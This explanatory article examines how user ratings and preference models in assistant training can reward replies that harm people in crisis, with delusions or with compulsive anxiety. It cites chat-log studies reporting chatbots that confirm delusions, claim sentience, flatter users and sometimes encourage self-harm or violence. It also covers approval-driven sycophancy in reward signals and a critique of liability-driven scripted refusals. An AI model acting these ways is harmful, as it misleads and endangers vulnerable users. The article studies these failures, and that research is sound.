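# Why feedback from users in crisis or holding delusions can push assistant training toward harm

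## How user ratings train an assistant, and whose ratings are scarce

People's ratings of replies partly shape how AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude respond. Some ratings come from users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, and others from people whom the companies pay to compare replies. Few come from users in a vulnerable state, meaning a period of acute crisis, delusion (a fixed false belief that survives contrary evidence) or compulsive anxiety. An assistant tuned on everybody else's ratings may serve these users badly. Training on more of their ratings could help fill this gap, but it could also make harmful replies more common, because a person with a delusion may reward a reply that agrees with it, and a person planning suicide may reward one that helps with the plan.

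### From a rating to a changed model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that continues documents but does not hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains the model on example replies written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

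A model writes far too many replies during this stage for people to score them all, so developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to score the replies in their place. They show a person two replies to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, repeat this many thousands of times, and train the reward model to predict the choices. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

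The mathematics is short. The reward model gives each reply a number r. In the usual formulation, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The number r therefore represents only predicted approval. Replies score high if they have what raters prefer, whether that is truth or agreement, and the formula has no term for whether a reply helped the rater.

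A thumbs-up gives less information than a comparison because the user saw only one reply, but a model can also be trained to predict thumbs ratings, and developers can use its predictions as a reward. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings in an April 2025 update. It began to withdraw the update within days because the assistant had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or good advice. Ratings can also shape an assistant without being used in training. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired replies and how much they use it.

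A user's rating joins a pool of ratings that shapes a later version of the assistant, not the one the user is talking to. Everyone then uses that later version, so one person's thumbs-up affects replies to strangers. The reward model scores each reply in the context of the conversation before it, so in principle it can score replies to a frightened person by a different standard from replies to a programmer. It can do this only to the extent that the preference data (the collected ratings and comparisons) include conversations with frightened people.

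User ratings are one of several training signals. OpenAI also rewards replies for being correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals determine how the model responds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that developers now also train on synthetic data, which models write from such a specification or from a "constitution" of principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part.

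### Ratings from inside the conversation and ratings from outside it

Users rate replies during the conversation, while they have a personal stake in it, and often give no reason. Hired annotators read the exchange later and apply set criteria, with no personal stake in the answer. The user knows whether the reply calmed or frightened them, and knows facts the annotator doesn't, such as whether a neighbour really put up a camera last week. But the annotator can judge the reply without being frightened. Both judgements go into preference data, but "user rating" here means only the user's.

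Developers say they use both human reviewers and user feedback. Anthropic's notice on model training describes reviewers who evaluate several replies to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and it lists conversations that users submit as feedback among the company's data sources. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the text corpus. According to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policy documents, Anthropic engages its human reviewers through data-work platforms to choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

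According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It first separates the feedback from the user's identity, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also means that a thumbs-up given during a crisis is stored without anything the same person wrote in a new conversation after recovering.

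OpenAI's terms are similar. A thumbs rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its flagship model, states that the company may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings. OpenAI and its vendors also create data, some of it with experienced professionals. The summary doesn't give the number of ratings or how users' ratings are weighted against professionals' judgements. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) finds that developers in general disclose little about post-training.

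OpenAI has also enlisted clinicians to help improve ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 of them wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of replies from different models or advised on the approach. When psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with one another in 71–77% of cases. Since even trained clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of these replies, a disagreement between an annotator and a user in distress does not by itself prove the user wrong.

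### How common vulnerable states are in chats

The best figure for Claude comes from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group. They used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. One model screened out irrelevant exchanges, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the user's vulnerability in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. "Severe" meant that the user's capacity seemed severely compromised, for example in an acute crisis or where someone's safety was at imminent risk. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. They estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of these.

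A machine estimated the figure from text alone. Over 95% of the machine's grades fell within one step of a human reader's, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale, and the screening discarded roughly one in ten of the conversations it should have kept. The category is also wider than delusion, crisis and compulsive anxiety, because it includes people left vulnerable by a major life change or isolation.

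OpenAI counts users instead of conversations and looks for narrower signs. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Its estimates for messages were lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent, including implicit signs. The Australian Psychological Society puts the weekly user counts at 560,000 and 1.2 million. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but gave no new prevalence figures. If the shares had held, the counts would have risen to about 630,000 and 1.35 million.

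OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially because these conditions are rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false positives than true cases. The same problem affects any proposal to treat these users' ratings differently. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds all 7 but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 107 people, 100 of whom are not in that state. A stricter detector would produce fewer false positives but miss more true cases. OpenAI's figures cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the assistant, but have no separate category for compulsive anxiety.

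These users are also hard to find by asking about psychiatric history, because people in a first episode of psychosis often have no diagnosis to declare. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases labelled "AI psychosis" involved patients in their first episode. The result comes from a single centre and covers only people who reached care. Many more people bring mental health questions to chatbots. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of over 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, in which 13.1% consulted generative AI for mental health advice, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21.

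Many people use an assistant while in crisis or holding delusions, but they are a small share of all users and so provide very little of the rating data. If ratings came in proportion to use, 100,000 rated conversations would include about 330 with signs of severe vulnerability. Among 100,000 rated messages, about ten would show signs of psychosis or mania, and those ten would involve quite different beliefs. A reward model scoring a reply to someone with a delusion therefore relies almost wholly on what other people liked in other conversations. The real proportions may be higher or lower, since people in distress may rate replies more or less often than others do.

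### The case for adding their ratings

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make the general case for wider representation. Much of the data for RLHF has come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, who do not resemble the people who use the resulting models. The method then averages their preferences into a single reward model, in which a minority's wishes tend to disappear. If developers optimise for some populations and ignore others, benefit and harm fall unequally. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also examined survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, appearing in 49% of the answers, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views.

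The study is not about mental illness, but its argument applies strongly here. If people who are well differ this much, their average is a poor guide to what helps someone who has not slept for four days. A reply that a rested annotator finds caring may seem impersonal to a person in crisis, and a helpline number may be useless to someone who rang it an hour ago. The person in the conversation can report this, while an annotator can only guess. A developer that leaves out such reports is still choosing how to treat people in crisis, but is basing that choice on other people's preferences.

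People also have a stake in how an assistant treats them at their worst, which gives them a claim to a say in its training whether or not their ratings improve it. A psychiatric diagnosis does not remove that claim. Many ratings from a person with schizophrenia concern recipes and spreadsheets and are as good as anyone's. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that user "however well-intentioned" it is. A company that decides what people in distress ought to like, without asking them, could be criticized for the same reason.

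All this supports asking these users for ratings, but it supports training on those ratings only if they are evidence of what a good reply is. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale regard better sampling as comparatively easy. They think the harder problem is that developers have not settled whether they are aligning to momentary preferences or deeper values, and that a choice between two replies does not reveal the rater's reason or whether it was sound.

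### Three people and a button

Three invented cases show what is at stake, and the later sections return to them.

A man is sure that his neighbours are surveilling him. He describes a parked van, a flickering router and a remark over the fence, and asks the assistant whether he is right. The assistant could confirm the plot. Sharma and colleagues found a cluster of real conversations like this, in which Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof and used words such as "CONFIRMED", while users built ever larger theories on each confirmation. The assistant could instead take his fear seriously without endorsing the belief. OpenAI has published a sample reply of this kind, in which the assistant acknowledges that a user is scared that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this. Acknowledging a feeling differs from validation,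 which means endorsing the belief or plan behind it. In the neighbours' case, the assistant cannot see the street, so it cannot rule out that they are spying, which does sometimes happen.

A woman asks an assistant every night whether a symptom is cancer, though her doctor has examined it and found nothing wrong. The assistant can truthfully repeat that cancer is very unlikely, and she will feel better until the relief fades and she asks again. Or it can decline to go back over the evidence and talk with her about the worry itself. If the reassurance harms her, it does so through repetition, even though each reply may be accurate.

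Suppose a person has decided to die and asks an assistant for help with a plan. The assistant could give that help, or it could refuse, keep talking with the person and direct them to a crisis line, which is how OpenAI says it trains its models to respond.

Each of the three can rate the assistant's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a reward model trained on those ratings would treat them like any others. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices. A rating from someone in crisis or holding a delusion may not measure what is good for them.

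## What people in crisis or with delusions tend to want from a reply

Psychologists and psychiatrists have studied what people ask of those around them when they are frightened, suicidal or sure of something false, and what happens when they get it. Their research suggests that a man who suspects his neighbours, a woman who fears cancer or a person planning suicide may prefer a reply that makes things worse. Almost all of this research concerns how patients interact with doctors, therapists or relatives. The participants did not rate chatbots, so we can only infer from what patients wanted which replies users would reward with a thumbs-up.

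### Delusions and the reply that agrees

A man with the delusion that his neighbours are plotting against him believes the plot is real, so a reply that confirms it seems accurate to him and one that doubts it seems mistaken. He can rate both replies in good faith for truthfulness, which many people say they want from an AI, and still give the higher rating to the one that confirms his delusion.

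People who hold a delusion with great conviction tend to find it hard to consider that they could be wrong. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of meta-analyses, reports a medium to large link between this inflexibility and conviction among patients with delusions, but only a small link between inflexibility and how much the delusion preoccupied or distressed them.

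According to *Clinical and Structural Differences in Delusions Across Diagnoses*, people with delusions also favour information that supports the delusion and avoid or reject information that counts against it. Researchers typically test this by describing a scene one sentence at a time and asking people to re-rate several explanations after each one. People with schizophrenia and delusions more often keep an explanation that later sentences have undermined. If the man reads an assistant's reply in the same way, he will notice the sentence that calls the parked van odd and pass over the one that calls it ordinary.

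A better-known but less secure idea is that people with delusions jump to conclusions, meaning that they decide on little evidence. In the beads task, which tests this, people watch beads come out of one of two jars with different mixes of colours and say when they are ready to guess which jar it is. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* counts over 50 studies, most of which found that people with delusions or psychosis jumped to conclusions. But in *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, researchers gave a version of the task to 300 patients and 51 healthy people and found the habit in 53% of the patients and 41% of the healthy people, a difference that chance could explain. The healthy group was small enough to hide a real difference. Among the patients, jumping to conclusions had no significant correlation with conviction, and that result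 is harder to dismiss. Inflexibility and the rejection of contrary evidence are better reasons to expect a person with a delusion to prefer agreement.

Doubt can also feel like an attack. Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016), in *Resist the negation reflex*, explain why therapists generally avoid confronting a delusion directly. A therapist who hears one can feel compelled to deny it to defend their own belief in a stable reality. The denial then provokes reactance, the resistance people feel when pressed to give up a view. Someone who believes they are being persecuted may also see anyone who denies the plot as a dupe or an accomplice. The man could give a doubting reply a thumbs-down because of that suspicion, however good the reply was.

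People with delusions can trust someone who does not share their beliefs. *Intent to Understand the Meaning of Psychotic Symptoms During Patient-Psychiatrist Interactions* cites evidence that clinicians can build an alliance with such patients, and that psychotherapy for psychosis can work even where medication has not. But such trust usually grows over many meetings, while a user judges a single reply in seconds, perhaps next to another reply that simply agrees.

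### Compulsive anxiety and the reassurance cycle

The woman who asks every night about cancer may know that her fear is out of proportion. Cognitive-behavioural therapists call her repeated asking reassurance-seeking and describe it as a cycle. She notices an ache and pictures a tumour. The fear is hard to bear, so she asks. The assistant answers that cancer is very unlikely, and she feels better within a minute or two. The relief rewards her for asking, which makes her more likely to ask the next time she is afraid. Then doubt returns, because no answer can be certain. Perhaps she left out a detail, or the ache has moved since. Because an answer has ended the fear every time, she never finds out that it would have died down without one.

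*Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, Morley and colleagues, 1997) followed 60 people after a specialist told them that a camera examination of their stomach showed nothing serious. Their worry fell markedly straight after the consultation. Among patients who were generally very anxious about their health, it rose again within 24 hours and was still raised a year later. Less anxious patients stayed reassured, so a single reassuring answer does most people no harm.

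*Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (van den Hout and Kindt, 2003) suggests one reason why certainty fades. In the experiment, healthy students who repeatedly checked a virtual gas stove remembered the last check as accurately as a comparison group did, but their memory of it was less vivid and they trusted it less. Checking a stove is not the same as questioning an assistant, though both are repeated attempts to remove a doubt.

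Therapists call it accommodation when relatives answer the questions or help with checking and avoidance. *A meta-analysis of family accommodation and OCD symptom severity* (Wu, McGuire et al., 2016) pooled 41 studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder and found a correlation of about 0.4 between accommodation and symptom severity. This correlation alone does not show that accommodation does harm, because families may accommodate more often when the illness is worse.

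A trial by Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues, *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (2020), gives better evidence. They randomly assigned 124 anxious children to standard therapy or to a programme in which the therapist saw only the parents. The parents learned to accommodate the anxiety less, while telling the child that they understood the fear and were confident the child could cope with it. These children did about as well as those who had therapy themselves. The programme had several parts and was tested only on children and their parents, so the trial supports the advice to stop answering the question but doesn't prove that it works for adults using a chatbot.

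If the woman presses thumbs-up, she probably does so when she feels most relieved. The harm comes the next night, often in a new conversation, so the rating cannot reflect it. A hired annotator might well make the same mistake, because the reply is kind and correct, and nothing in it shows that it is the fortieth of its kind. A reply that declines to go over the evidence again leaves her afraid for longer, and she may rate it as cold or evasive. None of these studies measured how people with compulsive anxiety rate either kind of reply.

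### Suicidal crisis and the duration of intent

*Understanding suicidal pathways through the lens of a Dual-System Model of Suicidality* proposes that people who are panicking, agitated or ruminating relentlessly have fewer mental resources for monitoring themselves or restraining themselves for the sake of long-term goals. Escape from the pain can then seem like the only thing that matters, and they can come to see a reply as useful only if it offers that escape.

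People considering suicide often also want to live. According to *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts*, a person can have motives for suicide and reasons for staying alive at the same time, and only a third of people who contemplate suicide make an attempt. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a reply that helped them plan a suicide, the rating reflects only their motives for suicide.

The balance can shift quickly. *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) reports on interviews with 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt, and 74.4% said they made the attempt within ten minutes of deciding to. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for a day or more. *Duration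 of suicide process among suicide attempters* (Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues), a study in India, found a median of 30 minutes for the whole process.

These figures rest on survivors' memories. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate or minimize an attempt afterwards, and that attempts which end in death may develop differently. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* goes further, claiming that people who die by suicide have planned it for weeks, months or even years, and that impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can think about suicide for years and still move from decision to act within minutes. Means Matter's *When?* cites a survey of people who had nearly died in an attempt, in which 24% said they had decided less than five minutes beforehand and another 47% said an hour or less.

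In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues surveyed people in real time to avoid relying on memory. For 42 days, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts answered surveys on their phones, sometimes hours apart and sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. They completed 20,255 surveys, rating their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so from 0 to 10. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. Intent faded faster than desire. A person's current intent helped predict their later intent for two to three hours, while current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours. The estimated length of a severe spell of desire was 9.5 hours based on surveys spaced hours apart, but 1.4 hours based on the ten-minute surveys.

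A rating given during a brief suicidal spell could easily outlast the wish behind it. It would then be a state-driven rating, one that comes from the vulnerable state and that the person would probably reverse once the state had passed. The studies make this likely for many ratings of help with a suicide plan, but none of them had participants rate a reply twice. Some people's suicidal thoughts also persist, and their ratings might not change by the next morning.

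People in crisis also keep some insight into how they will feel later. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024) asked 94 adults from a 42-day study of the same design to predict each night how strong their suicidal thoughts would be the next day. On average they predicted slightly worse thoughts than they went on to have, but an exact prediction was the most common result. They also predicted their suicidal intent exactly on 57.1% of days. That figure may overstate their insight, because many people with suicidal thoughts report no intent on most occasions, which makes "none" an easy prediction. The participants' predictions also drew on how suicidal they felt at the time, so a person at the worst point of a crisis may expect the feeling to last.

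### Depression and unfavourable feedback

A depressed person with a low opinion of themselves may prefer criticism to praise because it matches how they see themselves. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues call this self-verification. They argue that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because this makes other people's behaviour predictable and their own sense of self stable.

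In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (1996), Giesler, Josephs and Swann offered people a choice between a favourable and an unfavourable assessment of their personality. Among depressed participants, 82% chose the unfavourable one, compared with 64% of non-depressed participants with low self-esteem and 25% of those with high self-esteem. Some may have hoped to learn from the criticism, and choosing to read an assessment is different from approving of it afterwards.

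Even so, the choice resembles the comparisons that reward models learn from. Suppose a depressed user writes that her friends would be better off without her. She may see a reply that lists her good qualities as ignorant or false, and one that agrees she has been a burden as honest. If she prefers the harsh reply, she is rewarding sycophancy, because that reply tells her what she already believes. A developer who checked for sycophancy by looking only for excessive praise would miss it.

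### The chat logs of 19 people who reported harm

The most direct evidence about delusions in chatbot conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the chat histories of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. Many came from a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of those conversations, 81% were with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8% were with GPT-5. OpenAI has since superseded both models.

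The team wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to each message, using the three previous messages as context. On a test sample of 560 messages, its codes matched those of the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time. Agreement was much worse for some codes, so the percentages are rough estimates. For suicidal and violent thoughts, two of the researchers checked every message the model had flagged and removed the errors.

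Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and in 37.5% they attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Moore and colleagues put overall sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage of their paper and more than 80% in another, but they define it broadly, including summaries that reflect the user's words back to them, which therapists also use. The chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it and told the user that it was unique and important.

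The users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts about other people. The paper again gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, 17% and 33.3%.

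Conversations also went on longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for longer anyway may have been more affectionate. Either way, a company that judged the chatbot by how much people used it would have counted these conversations as successes.

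Moore and colleagues selected cases involving harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so their figures do not apply to chatbot users in general. The logs also record what these people kept coming back to, sometimes over tens of thousands of messages, rather than how they rated the replies. The later reports of harm suggest that at least some of them changed their minds about it, though not all did so completely. One participant, who had realised that the chatbot might have lied, still wrote to it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

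### How earlier replies shape the person who rates later ones

The logs don't show whether the chatbot was leading the user or the user was leading the chatbot. The chatbot may only have echoed beliefs that would have grown anyway, much as earlier patients built radio and television into their delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a statistical model of 390,447 messages from 19 users' chats, gathered through the same support group and media contacts and labelled with the same method. Each message carried a single label for whether it endorsed a delusion, and 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' were labelled as doing so.

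The model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. For a user's message, it has the form

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the same for the user's own. Each delusional message raises the relevant z by a step, and z then shrinks by a fixed proportion each turn. The influence builds up if new delusional messages arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded. The β values weight the two influences. A second equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's messages. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

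| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The chatbot's effect on itself was by far the largest on average. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, the model fitted the data much worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom, far more than chance would produce.

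This is evidence of influence in both directions, but not proof. In the model, the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. But a third factor, such as a night without sleep or an alarming event in the street, could push both sides of a conversation in the same direction. An experiment could settle this, but it would require deliberately encouraging people's delusions. The model also assumes the labels are correct, although about a third of the user messages labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human readers.

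The chatbot's earlier replies strongly influence its later ones, which also limits how much of the problem user ratings can explain. Pre-training alone may produce this effect, because a chatbot that has already confirmed many plots in a conversation is likely to confirm another, even if no one ever rewarded it for doing so. Training on ratings may make the first endorsement more likely but not be the reason the chatbot keeps endorsing the user's beliefs.

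If the influence on users is real, a rating is no longer an independent check on the assistant. Suppose the man has received thirty replies that treat the van, the router and the remark over the fence as signs of a plot, and the next reply says the assistant has no evidence of one. That reply contradicts the assistant's earlier messages and a belief they helped to build. He may now give it a thumbs-down, though he might have given the same reply a thumbs-up on the first evening. The reward model described earlier is trained on his rating as though the assistant had no part in forming his preference. The chat-log studies did not include ratings, so this last step is again an inference, but it assumes only that people rate replies by what they believe at the time.

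### Well-founded complaints about crisis replies

People in crisis may value honesty as much as anyone else, and some of the replies they object to are bad replies. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some chatbots answer signs of a crisis with a refusal and a standard hotline number mainly because this protects their developers from liability. The user may not be able to afford the service on offer, or may have had a bad experience with it before. A teenager who is talking about their distress for the first time may take the scripted message as a rejection and not try again.

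Kaveladze and colleagues offer this as an argument, and the teenager is hypothetical. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and they propose legal protection for developers who follow agreed design guidelines. But the chat logs give their complaint some support. Moore and colleagues note that many of their participants went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot, and infer that a phone number may not be enough for everyone. They also cite research in which talking about suicidal thoughts helped patients, which counts against ending the conversation as soon as such thoughts come up.

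People in crisis do not seem to object to referrals as such. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside services, and were less concerned about potential harms. Kaveladze and colleagues recommend that the assistant respond much as a trained teacher or religious leader would, by asking directly about the risk, continuing to talk before and during the referral, and helping the person plan for their safety or even rehearse the call to a crisis line. They still want the assistant to recommend emergency care when it is needed, even if the user pushes back.

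A thumbs-down on a scripted hotline message can therefore mean different things. One user may have wanted help with a harmful plan and resented the refusal, while another may have wanted to talk and felt dismissed. Only the second user has found a real fault in the reply.

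## What users' ratings and trained preference models show

Sharma and colleagues examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude conversations to find out whether users approve of conversations that may mislead them. They then tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favours such replies. In experiments by two other teams, people rated assistants that agreed or disagreed with them. These studies all concern users in general, so we can only infer how people in a vulnerable state would rate the same replies.

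### Half a million rated conversations

The sample contains 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% of which received a thumbs-up. Claude models graded each conversation from none to severe on three risks. The first was that the assistant might distort the user's beliefs. They graded this risk moderate if a reply accepted a questionable belief and severe if it confirmed a delusion, for example about a government plot. The other two risks were that users might hand over to the assistant their moral judgements, such as whether they are a good person, or their personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The grades describe potential effects because transcripts rarely show how a conversation affected the user.

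For all three risks, conversations graded moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The pattern was the same in every subject area. Sharma and colleagues reason that these conversations should have received lower ratings if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it.

Part of the difference may come from timing. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Risky conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025, so more of them fell in months when approval was high. This alone could lift the approval rate for risky conversations above the average for the whole period, though by no more than about four percentage points. Sharma and colleagues describe a check by subject area but none by month.

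The screening may have contributed too. Before any grading, a smaller Claude model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant. It was told to keep those in which the user was unusually grateful or never pushed back, and grateful users are more likely to press thumbs-up. The effect may be small, because the model was also told to keep almost any conversation about feelings or personal decisions.

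A reader of the study's announcement, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, raised a different objection, that severe cases are so rare that a grader's mistakes could outnumber them. This is a good reason to doubt the estimates of how common severe cases are, but a weaker reason to doubt the ratings result, because ordinary conversations randomly misclassified as risky would pull the risky group's approval towards the average.

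### False beliefs and regretted actions

In some conversations, the user's messages showed that harm had actually occurred. Some users adopted a false belief that Claude had supported and wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Others sent a message that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. Approval was still above average for the first group but well below average for the second.

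Whether people regretted acting explains this split better than whether they acted. In their larger December 2025 sample, Sharma and colleagues found that people who adopted false beliefs often acted on them too, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and that most still held the belief afterwards. People who sent messages Claude had drafted often saw their mistake at once, because the other person was hurt or the words didn't sound like their own.

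This result follows partly from how the categories are defined. A conversation counts as a regretted action because the user expresses regret in it, and a user who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Similarly, a user who thanks Claude for revealing a conspiracy will probably rate the conversation well. Approval was also well below average where users had adopted moral judgements that were not their own, but that figure may rest on very few conversations, since the researchers found no such case in the December sample.

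Even so, the split shows that a rating can reflect harm only if the user recognises the harm before rating the conversation. The man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him would first have to stop believing it, and by then he may have no reason to reopen the chat. Someone who acts on a suicide plan may never be able to return and rate the reply.

### A test of a preference model

Developers usually train a preference model on many kinds of data, so its scores need not match users' ratings. To test one, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a risky reply, such as a claim to confirm or a plea to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew risky replies from a smaller Claude model instructed to be as validating and decisive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without that instruction, then wrote 32 replies to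 each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies were risky.

Anthropic's preference model, which had been trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, scored every reply. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which means taking N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over which reply is kept. Suppose 40% of the replies to a message are risky. If risk doesn't affect the scores, the kept reply will be risky about 40% of the time, whether N is 2 or 32. If risky replies tend to score higher, that share will rise as N grows, and if they tend to score lower, it will fall.

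The share of risky replies hardly changed, so this preference model would do little to make them more common. But an assistant that already gave such replies would probably keep giving them unless another training signal discouraged it. The preference model also seemed to favor risky replies less than the thumbs ratings would suggest, perhaps because its other training data offset some of the users' approval.

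Sharma and colleagues published four cases in which the preference model scored the risky reply higher than the safer one. In one, a tired person who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to decide what they should do next. Both replies tell them to eat and then return to their report, but the risky reply gives orders and scores 0.838, while the safer one leaves the decision to the user and scores −0.139. If these scores follow the formula given earlier, the preference model predicts that people would choose the risky reply about 73% of the time. In the case with the smallest gap between scores, where someone is nervous about confronting a roommate, it predicts about 60%.

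Many people would see nothing wrong with telling a hungry person to eat, so these examples are poor evidence about delusions. The 360 conversations included some about persecution, grandiose delusions and mental health crises, but the published result pools them with everyday problems. A flat average could hide a preference model that penalises confirming a user's belief in a plot but rewards giving orders. Sonnet 4.5 may also have written few replies that confirmed such beliefs, which would have left the preference model little to choose between. The judge was also unreliable, sometimes classifying near-identical replies differently or treating the same advice as safe because the assistant had added "but you know best".

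### Experiments on agreement

The thumbs ratings cannot show how the same users would have rated a different reply, but an experiment can, by randomly assigning people to an assistant that agrees with them or one that doesn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with a total of 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

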